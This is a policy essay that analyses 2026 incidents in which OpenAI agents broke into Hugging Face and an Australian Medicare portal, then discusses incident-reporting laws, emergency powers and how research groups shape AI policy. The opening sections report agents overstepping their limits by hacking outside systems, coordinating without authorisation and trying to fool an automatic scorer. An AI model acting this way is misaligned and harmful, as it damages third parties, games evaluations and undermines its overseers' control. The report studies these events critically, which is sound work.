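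On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of the store. They took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and let the tests resume on 7 July. The incident response leaders did not yet know that the message board existed or why it mattered.

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, removed the attackers and told the public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that an autonomous agent system carried out the attack, that the company did not know which model the system used, and that it had reported the incident to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

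A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to find evidence on 20 July that their own agents were responsible. The company told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July. It stopped the test immediately and had reportedly shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July. On 29 July, however, it found one more version and shut it down.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes from OpenAI's account that the company's monitoring was inadequate. That is correct, but monitoring had raised an alarm on 27 June, and the staff understood roughly what they were looking at. They seem to have lacked a rule requiring them to stop.

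### The Medicare breach

The second case started earlier and took far longer to come to light. Early on 19 June Australian time (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent opened non-public files, including aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

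Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that the government released in November. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. OpenAI later explained the gap by saying it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

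Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September, told Australia's signals intelligence agency that afternoon and took the portal offline at 6 p.m. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of it on 19 September. Earlier that day, a minister's aide had suggested contacting the Institute soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

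Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had good reason to complain that OpenAI took "way too long", but his own government also took nine days to get the news to his office.

### Would legal deadlines have helped?

The deadlines below run from the day OpenAI found out about each incident, assuming each was reportable. New York's law does not take effect until January 2027. The EU figure comes from the AI Act's code of practice, which gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

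| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 19 June | 11 July |
| OpenAI finds out | By 12 August, 54 days later | 20 July, 9 days later |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 10 September, after another 29 days | 20 July, the same day |
| New York's deadline (72 hours) | 15 August | 23 July |
| EU code's deadline (5 days) | 17 August | 25 July |
| California's deadline (15 days) | 27 August | 4 August |

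A legal deadline would not have made OpenAI notify Hugging Face any sooner. In the Medicare case, meeting one would have produced a report 14 to 26 days sooner. No deadline would have shortened the first 54 days, because the reporting period starts only when the developer discovers the incident, and a developer that doesn't look for incidents has none to report. The reports would also have gone to officials in New York, Brussels or California. None of these rules requires a developer to tell a foreign government that the developer's agent has broken into that government's website.

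State reporting laws probably did not apply to the Hugging Face attack. California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident in the same narrow way, and deception of the developer is the only category that does not require actual harm. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) think it could be argued that the agents deceived OpenAI and that the test was not designed to provoke this. But they think it would be hard to show that the attack revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which this category also requires.

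California agreed that the law did not apply. A state emergency services official told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts soon after OpenAI's, and that these did not trigger the law either. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, says Governor Newsom should have signed his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047.

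### A response plan, step by step

A full plan has seven parts: a definition of what to report, a duty officer at each developer, a route to government, authority to suspend a system, technical containment, notice to victims and other states, and an inquiry. Governments largely leave the duty officer and technical containment to developers. The table shows what exists for the other five.

| Part of the plan | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
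|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Shared by three states; no federal one | "Serious incidents" involving the most capable models | None specific to AI |
| Route to government | State offices | The Commission's AI Office | Voluntary contact with AISI or the National Cyber Security Centre |
| Authority to suspend | No clear power; officials have used export controls | The Commission can restrict or recall models on the market | General emergency powers, untried on AI |
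| Notice to others | Mainly general laws on data breaches | Data protection and cybersecurity law | Data protection and cybersecurity law |
| Inquiry | No standing investigator for AI | The Commission can demand documents and test models | Ministers can set up an inquiry that compels evidence |

The definition of a reportable incident should cover warnings as well as damage. Arnold and Llerena object that present laws make reporting depend on whether an incident shows increased risk, which a developer often can't tell until somebody has investigated. They would require reports of events that are unexpected, that show advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that reveal a safety failure. To keep this manageable, a company could send a short notice during an emergency and follow up with details. An agency could adjust the list as it learned which reports were useful.

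Someone then has to sort the reports. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's law into practice, lists this among the choices the state faces at the outset. Services Australia rated the Medicare breach "low" in impact, which fairly described the damage but was a poor guide to how much ministers would care that an AI agent had broken into a government system without being asked to. Two ratings would work better, one for the harm done and one for what the event reveals about control of the AI system.

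The duty officer must be reachable at any hour and able to stop a run. OpenAI now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. It expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a good rule, but it might not have stopped the test in June, because the staff on call thought the behaviour was real but tolerable. OpenAI's plan to list behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, addresses that mistake more directly.

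The company estimates that its present monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this. Sensitive monitoring can also produce too many false alarms. A system that wrongly flags one run in a million produces 1,000 false alarms for every billion runs, and staff who get that many pages may start to dismiss them.

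Duty officers would be more useful if developers and the companies that host their work had each other's phone numbers. Hugging Face's investigation found the name of an OpenAI server. With a number to call, Hugging Face might have identified the source up to four days sooner, although it is unclear when the company first noticed the name.

The route for reporting incidents to government is the easiest part to fix. In California, Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, already takes confidential reports through its cybersecurity centre. Arnold and Llerena want this information to reach federal agencies too, because states often lack the expertise and authority to handle threats to national security. In Australia, a single monitored address that alerted the signals agency and the AI Safety Institute at the same time could have saved most of the nine days.

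The law is weakest on the authority to suspend an AI system. Export controls can restrict who uses a model, but Congress did not design them to stop a dangerous experiment. Even the EU's stronger powers might not have applied to the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A better power would cover internal models and let a named official order a developer to stop a particular activity for a few days while experts examined the evidence.

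Containment means stopping the agents, cutting their connections, cancelling stolen credentials, securing the weights and preserving the records. Whether it works depends on how bad the loss of control is. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. A response plan would do little in the second kind of case, and he argues for investing immediately in resilience that would restrict what an AI system could attack. Both 2026 cases were far milder than either. OpenAI could shut its models down because it held the weights, and no developer can do that with an open-weight model.

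Prevention is therefore also needed. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) includes better protection of model weights in its recommendations to governments. Defenders also need tools that will work during an incident. When Hugging Face asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran an open-weight model on its own computers and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. It advises others to choose and test such a model before an incident.

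A developer should tell victims as soon as it has good reason to think its agent gained access to their systems, even if the details are unclear. With such a warning, Services Australia could have taken an old statistics portal offline in August with almost no disruption. Telling the public is harder to time, since an early announcement can help other attackers. The agency's security chief wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. Agreeing to a short delay is reasonable while engineers fix the weakness, but the delay needs an end date because both sides may have their own reasons to prefer silence.

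The inquiry's investigators need access and a broad enough remit. OpenAI invited METR and the research group Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face attack. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers 26 June to 13 July, a period that ends a week before OpenAI discovered its role. The outside investigators studied what the agents did, and the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's account of how the company responded.

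According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a thorough inquiry would need the ability to run the models involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data. It thinks a narrower first investigation could establish the basic facts sooner. In US aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board conducts such inquiries after accidents, whether or not the airline invites it.

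Exercises show whether these preparations work. RAND, an American research organisation, runs a series called "Day After AGI", in which participants play the president's senior security advisers and recommend a response to a crisis. These exercises test judgment at senior levels. Agencies could test lower levels at almost no cost. For example, they could send a practice alert to the public inbox at 2.42 a.m., when OpenAI's email arrived, and time how long it takes to reach someone who can act.

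### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The incident channel that the White House announced after the September summit is the international equivalent of a duty officer. According to VOA, Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed in September how each side would alert the other to a serious incident, but the channel was not yet working in mid-November. The two governments were still relying largely on direct contact between senior officials.

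That may be enough when the officials are awake, know each other and want to talk. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A working AI channel would need named people on duty on both sides, an agreed list of events that justify a call, and regular test messages. It would also help if both sides agreed that a call is not an admission of fault, because otherwise each government will wait to call until it is certain.

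The Medicare case shows that other states need something similar. Chatham House, a British research institute, recommends crisis procedures that international organisations can use without waiting for a new treaty. For example, the Financial Stability Board could extend its arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI, and a UN office could write a procedure for incidents that cross borders.

### How emergency planning can go wrong

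First accounts of an incident are often mistaken. In July, most people thought OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. METR and Redwood later found that the agents had already worked out how to produce answers, and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's report still describes the agents as looking for solutions online. A law drafted in July to secure test answers would have missed much of the problem.

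Blaming the wrong party could be much worse. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) thinks that if the model had come from a Chinese company, the result would have been an international crisis. The public did not know whose model it was for five days after Hugging Face's announcement, and a government under pressure to respond in that time might have guessed. A response plan should therefore separate steps that are safe whoever is to blame, such as disconnecting a system, from retaliation, which has to wait for proof.

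People also have reasons to misdescribe an incident. Those who want to halt AI development may call a small failure a warning shot, while developers may call a serious one an anomaly. Australia's deputy prime minister called the Medicare breach "utterly unacceptable" and its impact "relatively minor", and both descriptions were probably accurate.

Rushed laws can last a long time. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001. The government later used one section of it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. That section was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept renewing it until 2020. Presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. Opponents of early AI regulation can fairly cite these cases as reasons not to draft emergency powers at all.

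Emergency powers are better drafted before an emergency, when legislators have more time and less fear. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act is a better model than the Patriot Act. It lets ministers make emergency regulations quickly, but these lapse within 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them within a week. Ministers can then issue them again. For AI, a suspension order could last a week, apply to one named system and need a judge's approval to continue, and the government could publish its reasons once it was safe to do so.

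Temporary emergency powers suit rare events, but AI incidents may not stay rare. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects that damaging incidents may become a persistent problem as AI agents spread through the economy. If so, governments that treat each one as an emergency will either keep emergency rules in place permanently or stop paying attention. Ordinary investigators and security teams should handle most incidents, and governments should use emergency powers only when a system is still causing harm and its developer can't or won't stop it.

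## How research organisations influence policy and how to judge whether they did

In an emergency, officials use existing proposals, so a research organisation has to do most of its work before anyone asks for it. It also needs to write for a particular reader, because a paper addressed to "policymakers" lets each of them assume that someone else will act on it.

### From a decision to a draft

Policy research is best started from a decision that a named body will take by a known date. For example, the US Commerce Department is accepting public comments on its rule on renting chips abroad until 19 January 2027. Researchers then have to work out what the decision-makers need to know, since a specific answer is more useful to an official than a general warning about Chinese AI. In 2025, for instance, the Institute for Progress calculated how far one set of orders would increase China's stock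 of Nvidia's H20 chips.

The next step is to write a draft that somebody can use. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), an early proposal for company safety policies, came with a guide containing sample language for each part, so a company's lawyers could start by editing that text. The draft also has to arrive before the decision is made. METR met this condition when it commented on a generative AI document from NIST, the US standards agency, while the document was still a draft.

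Somebody then has to follow what happens after a policy is adopted, as the Carnegie Endowment did in its report on putting California's law into practice. The US government restricted H20 sales in April 2025 but allowed them again that summer, so an organisation that supported the restriction and stopped checking in May would have recorded a success that didn't last.

GovAI expected its policy team to leave most advocacy to others. This leaves researchers more time for research, but they may never learn what happened to their advice.

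### Forecasts and expert surveys

Officials often want to know when a danger will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, has tested how well people can predict this. In 2022 it asked 169 people about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were "superforecasters", who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives results for the first 38 of 172 questions.

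Superforecasters and experts both underestimated how fast AI would improve. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. But participants expected green technology to improve faster than it did.

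Across the 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the rule either. People who did well on short-term questions did not tend towards any particular view of long-term risk, so an official can't settle the argument about extinction by asking the people who best predicted last year's benchmarks.

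The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of experts. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter noted that the set had only 15 problems, so the difference between 14% and 33% is about three problems.

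Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI progress as well as underestimate it. In 2025, they predicted higher scores on several benchmarks than AI achieved, though Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* advises forecasters as a group not to change their views much in response. People also disagree about what benchmarks mean, so two experts can predict the same score but expect AGI to arrive decades apart.

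The main value of an expert panel may be to show officials how wide the disagreement is. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most forecasts were for much less progress than the heads of AI companies were predicting. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert's date for AGI, under a demanding definition, was still 2050.

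Careless wording can make the results of even a good survey misleading. The panel asked experts what share of their fellow panellists would later say that AI progress had been rapid, and the average answer was 23%. The Institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress. It corrected the text after readers complained, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025). An official who had already copied the number into a briefing would probably never have seen the correction.

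### Scenarios

A scenario gives officials a sequence of events instead of a probability. The best-known author of AI scenarios is Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project. In 2021 he wrote a forecast of the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of his later co-authors, praises the forecast highly but lists some misses. Kokotajlo expected the US to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022, and the wave of AI propaganda he expected did not appear.

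Lifland and Kokotajlo later graded their own predictions in *AI 2027* for the year 2025. Their overall figure of 65% of the predicted pace hides a wide spread:

| Subject | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85%, from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
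| Leading American company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The forecasters deserve credit for publishing a scorecard like this, which few others do. But they graded their own work, and the result depends on their method. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75% instead of 65%. They rejected that method because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned compute, which is a reasonable argument, though an independent grader would have been more convincing. Progress in the length of coding tasks AI can complete was either slightly ahead of schedule or a third behind, because the graph they originally published contained an error.

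In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing *AI 2027*, but that it had moved later by publication. They kept the year because changing it would have meant rewriting much of the story. Lawfare gives Kokotajlo's median as 2028 at publication, 2030 in late 2025 and about 2028 again in August 2026.

Each detail added to a scenario also makes it less likely to come true as written, but a scenario built only from the most likely next events will have too few surprises. Lifland gives the example of a shocking event with a 3% chance of happening each month. The most likely scenario for any given month leaves it out, but the chance that it happens at least once in three years is 67% (1 − 0.97<sup>36</sup>). He thinks *AI 2027* probably contained too few surprises. Scenarios are therefore more useful for finding gaps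 in a plan than for setting its schedule.

### Wargames

In a wargame, players act as governments or companies and pursue competing goals, while an umpire decides what happens. The *AI 2027* team drew on wargames, according to *The AI 2027 Report* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025).

Kokotajlo's favourite example is the Battle of Midway in 1942. When Japanese officers war-gamed their plan beforehand, the officer playing the Americans put his fleet in the north and wrecked the Japanese force. His colleagues dismissed the result because they thought the Americans didn't know about the attack. The Americans did know, and Japan lost four aircraft carriers in the battle.

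The officers learned from the game that their plan depended on surprise, but not whether they would have it. Wargames are a good way to find hidden assumptions like this, or a power that everybody thought someone else had. But they are a poor way to estimate probabilities, because there are few games, the players aren't the real leaders and the designers decide what each move can achieve. Drawing on 43 games over four years, the organisers of Intelligence Rising, a game about AI strategy, reported that good outcomes almost always required rivals to cooperate. This finding is useful, but it may partly reflect the game's rules, which the same people wrote and which made competition tempting.

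### Draft laws and people in government

Outside groups can influence policy by writing model legislation, which is a draft bill for legislators to introduce. In 2019 USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity found that, over eight years, American state legislators had introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model legislation, and that more than 2,100 had become law. Business lobbies wrote many of the models, so the method favours groups that have lawyers and can keep trying.

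The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored California's AI safety bill SB 1047, meaning it backed the bill from outside the legislature. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024 but asked a group of experts for advice, and their report helped shape SB 53 the next year. Judged on the day of the veto, the sponsors' work would have looked like a complete failure.

Research organisations can also place people in government. An official who understands the subject can spot a bad definition in a draft and know whom to call. There is little evidence of what such people achieve, because their work is confidential and they serve the office that hosts them. Funders can count placements, but the number is weak evidence of any effect on policy.

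### Capability thresholds, from proposal to law

The idea of responsible scaling policies can be traced from a research organisation to AI companies. In September 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed that developers say in advance which dangerous abilities they could not yet handle safely, and pause if tests found one. AISafety.info's *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* notes that Anthropic published the first such policy that month, with four safety levels. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, 16 companies also promised at a summit in Seoul to set their own thresholds.

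The idea then entered the EU's code of practice in July 2025, California's SB 53 in September, and New York's RAISE Act. METR's proposal had five parts, and not all of them survived the journey to California:

| METR's proposal | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|
| **Limits:** name the abilities that would make further scaling unsafe | Developers describe thresholds that they choose themselves |
| **Protections:** say what safeguards those abilities require | Developers describe how they reduce risks and protect model weights |
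| **Evaluation:** test for early warning signs | Developers describe their assessments and their use of outside testers |
| **Response:** pause if the safeguards aren't ready | No duty to pause |
| **Accountability:** let outsiders check, and don't change the rules quietly | Developers publish the framework, justify changes and face fines |

The paperwork became law but the pause did not, and even Anthropic has dropped its pledge.

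### Judging influence

An organisation that wants an honest answer about its influence can do four things.

1. **State beforehand what would count.** Name the decision, the change and the date.
2. **Ask what would have happened anyway.** If the same rule would have come a year later, the organisation can claim credit for a year.
3. **Seek testimony from the people who decided.** Ask what they read, when, and what they would otherwise have done. It is best to ask someone who disagrees with the organisation, since friends tend to be generous.
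4. **Count harm as well as success.** Include good proposals that the work displaced.

Evidence that a paper influenced policy is useful only if it would be less likely had the paper made no difference. Suppose there is initially a 30% chance that a paper changed a rule. If the rule contains the paper's unusual wording, which might be ten times as likely if the paper had an effect, the chance rises to 81%. If an official read the paper, which might be only 1.2 times as likely if it had an effect, the chance rises to 34%. Even copied wording may show only that the paper changed how officials wrote a rule they would have made anyway.

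METR's thresholds do fairly well on the first point. In 2023, METR wrote that more than one developer could realistically adopt a "reasonably strong" policy within a few months. OpenAI's policy came within three months, so the forecast succeeded if that first version was reasonably strong. METR also hoped that companies' practices and the people who had carried them out would later help regulators. The laws built on those practices, but METR never said what would count as failure.

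It is harder to judge what would have happened anyway. Anthropic published its policy a week before METR published its page, so the page can't have caused it. But METR had already been consulting "several parties" and may have influenced the policy through those conversations. *Advanced AI Governance* notes that a significant share of important work in this field is unpublished, so a history based on public documents will often credit the wrong source. The British government was also pressing companies to publish safety policies before its summit in November 2023, so some kind of policy would probably have appeared without METR.

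METR's page cites a press release from a California state senator, a speech by the British technology secretary and Anthropic's announcement, all of which discussed responsible scaling. These public statements suggest influence because they show that the idea had reached people with power, but they don't show what those people would have done without it. The staff who drafted SB 53 could say more about that.

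One serious possible harm, which some critics feared, is that voluntary policies would take the place of regulation or a pause. METR edited its page a month after publication to say that it didn't intend them as a substitute for regulation. But others used the idea against campaigners for a pause. *RSPs are pauses done right*, a 2023 essay, criticises these campaigners for having no coherent policy and offers METR's idea as a concrete alternative. California's law also lets developers choose their own thresholds, which may be a legacy of the idea's voluntary origins.

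METR probably led to the policies being adopted earlier and gave them a common structure. There is weaker evidence that METR made the laws stricter, and METR may have made a legal duty to pause less likely.

### What the vice president's reading changed

*AI 2027* reached a much larger audience. Rodriguez and Cox claim that millions of people read it, including Vice President JD Vance. Lifland says that reaching a wide audience was one of the aims, so it succeeded on that measure, but a large readership does not show that it influenced policy.

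In February 2025, two months before publication, Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Fortune (2025) called him a vocal critic of European technology rules. Miles Brundage, in *Emergency blog post*, lists Vance's main themes as the benefits of AI, American leadership and the danger of too much regulation.

In May 2025 Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper and was worried about the subject. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Some readers find it remarkable that a vice president would consider pausing at all. Others think he mainly learned to fear losing to China, which is nearly the opposite of what the authors wanted.

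Vance's later record shows little sign of a change. The administration called its AI plan of July 2025 "Winning the Race", and in September 2026 Vance was still praising its preference for working with companies over regulating them. The White House did become more interested in safety in 2026, but by then OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and more than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed a letter. The Pope had also published an encyclical on AI, and Vance praised what he had read of it (*Vance hails Pope Leo's AI encyclical as 'profound'*). Nobody can separate the effect of one scenario from the effects of these events without Vance's help.

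The authors' stated aims also make success hard to test. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the aim of the sequel, *AI 2040*, was careful analysis, not persuasion, and told Axios that it is good to recommend the right thing even to people who probably won't listen. That is a respectable position for a researcher, but a funder who pays for influence needs a more specific goal.

### When advice feeds a race

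The researcher Richard Ngo argues that the AI Futures Project inadvertently reinforces the narrative of a race with China by writing about it so much. He would rather reject the premise, since a country that loses control of its AI hasn't won anything. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the group wanted to start from the views Washington already held, but that Ngo may be right. Kokotajlo also regrets that *AI 2040* includes almost no serious domestic regulation before a deal with China, because domestic rules might come first and make a deal easier.

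Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the idea of an AI race through newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The group did not invent this idea, but companies can also use a safety researcher's vivid account of Chinese spies stealing an American model to argue for faster AI development. Researchers can reduce this risk by asking a hostile reader to summarise the draft before publication.

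Publishing dangerous details is a related risk. In 2022 researchers at a small drug company showed that their software could propose 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in under six hours. They described the result so that governments would take notice, but didn't publish the list. Organisations that study AI attacks can likewise give officials the full version and publish only a summary.

### Friends, funders and lobbyists

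On its 2023 page, METR thanks Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, among others. Christiano, who supplied much of the thinking, had worked at OpenAI and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Karnofsky, who helped with the framing, co-founded Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk. He is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in 2025. These connections help explain how the idea spread so quickly. They also mean that many of the people who judged it already knew the people behind it.

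In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics in Washington said the fellows drew attention away from present harms and towards speculative dangers, and that the licensing rules favoured by some of the fellows' allies would protect leading companies. Horizon's defenders reply that it takes no policy positions and that fellows work for their host offices. Congress has few technical staff, and without the fellows many offices would rely more on company lobbyists. Both points can be true, and it helps to disclose funding and to have funders who disagree with one another.

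Influence that depends on close ties to one administration is also easily lost. Politico reported that RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, had helped to shape President Biden's executive order on AI that year. President Trump later revoked the order. Proposals with supporters in both parties may take longer to write, but a change of government is less likely to undo them.

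From 2021, the Future of Life Institute urged the EU to cover general-purpose AI in the AI Act, whose first draft largely ignored it. GovAI's Markus Anderljung later helped lead one of the groups that wrote the Act's code of practice. Critics think such people brought speculative fears into a law about products. More than 150 European executives warned in 2023 that the draft Act would harm competitiveness, and Meta refused to sign the code. Defenders reply that without these rules, small firms that build on a large model would bear duties that only its developer could meet. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, complained that the code's drafters gave AI companies better access than anyone else.

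Industry has far more money than research organisations. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl estimated in 2025 that technology companies spend €151 million a year lobbying the EU. In the United States, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund that year with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. The fund is larger than the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress wants for the government's testing centre. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports regulation, so AI companies may be funding both sides even when politicians hear from supporters and opponents of regulation.
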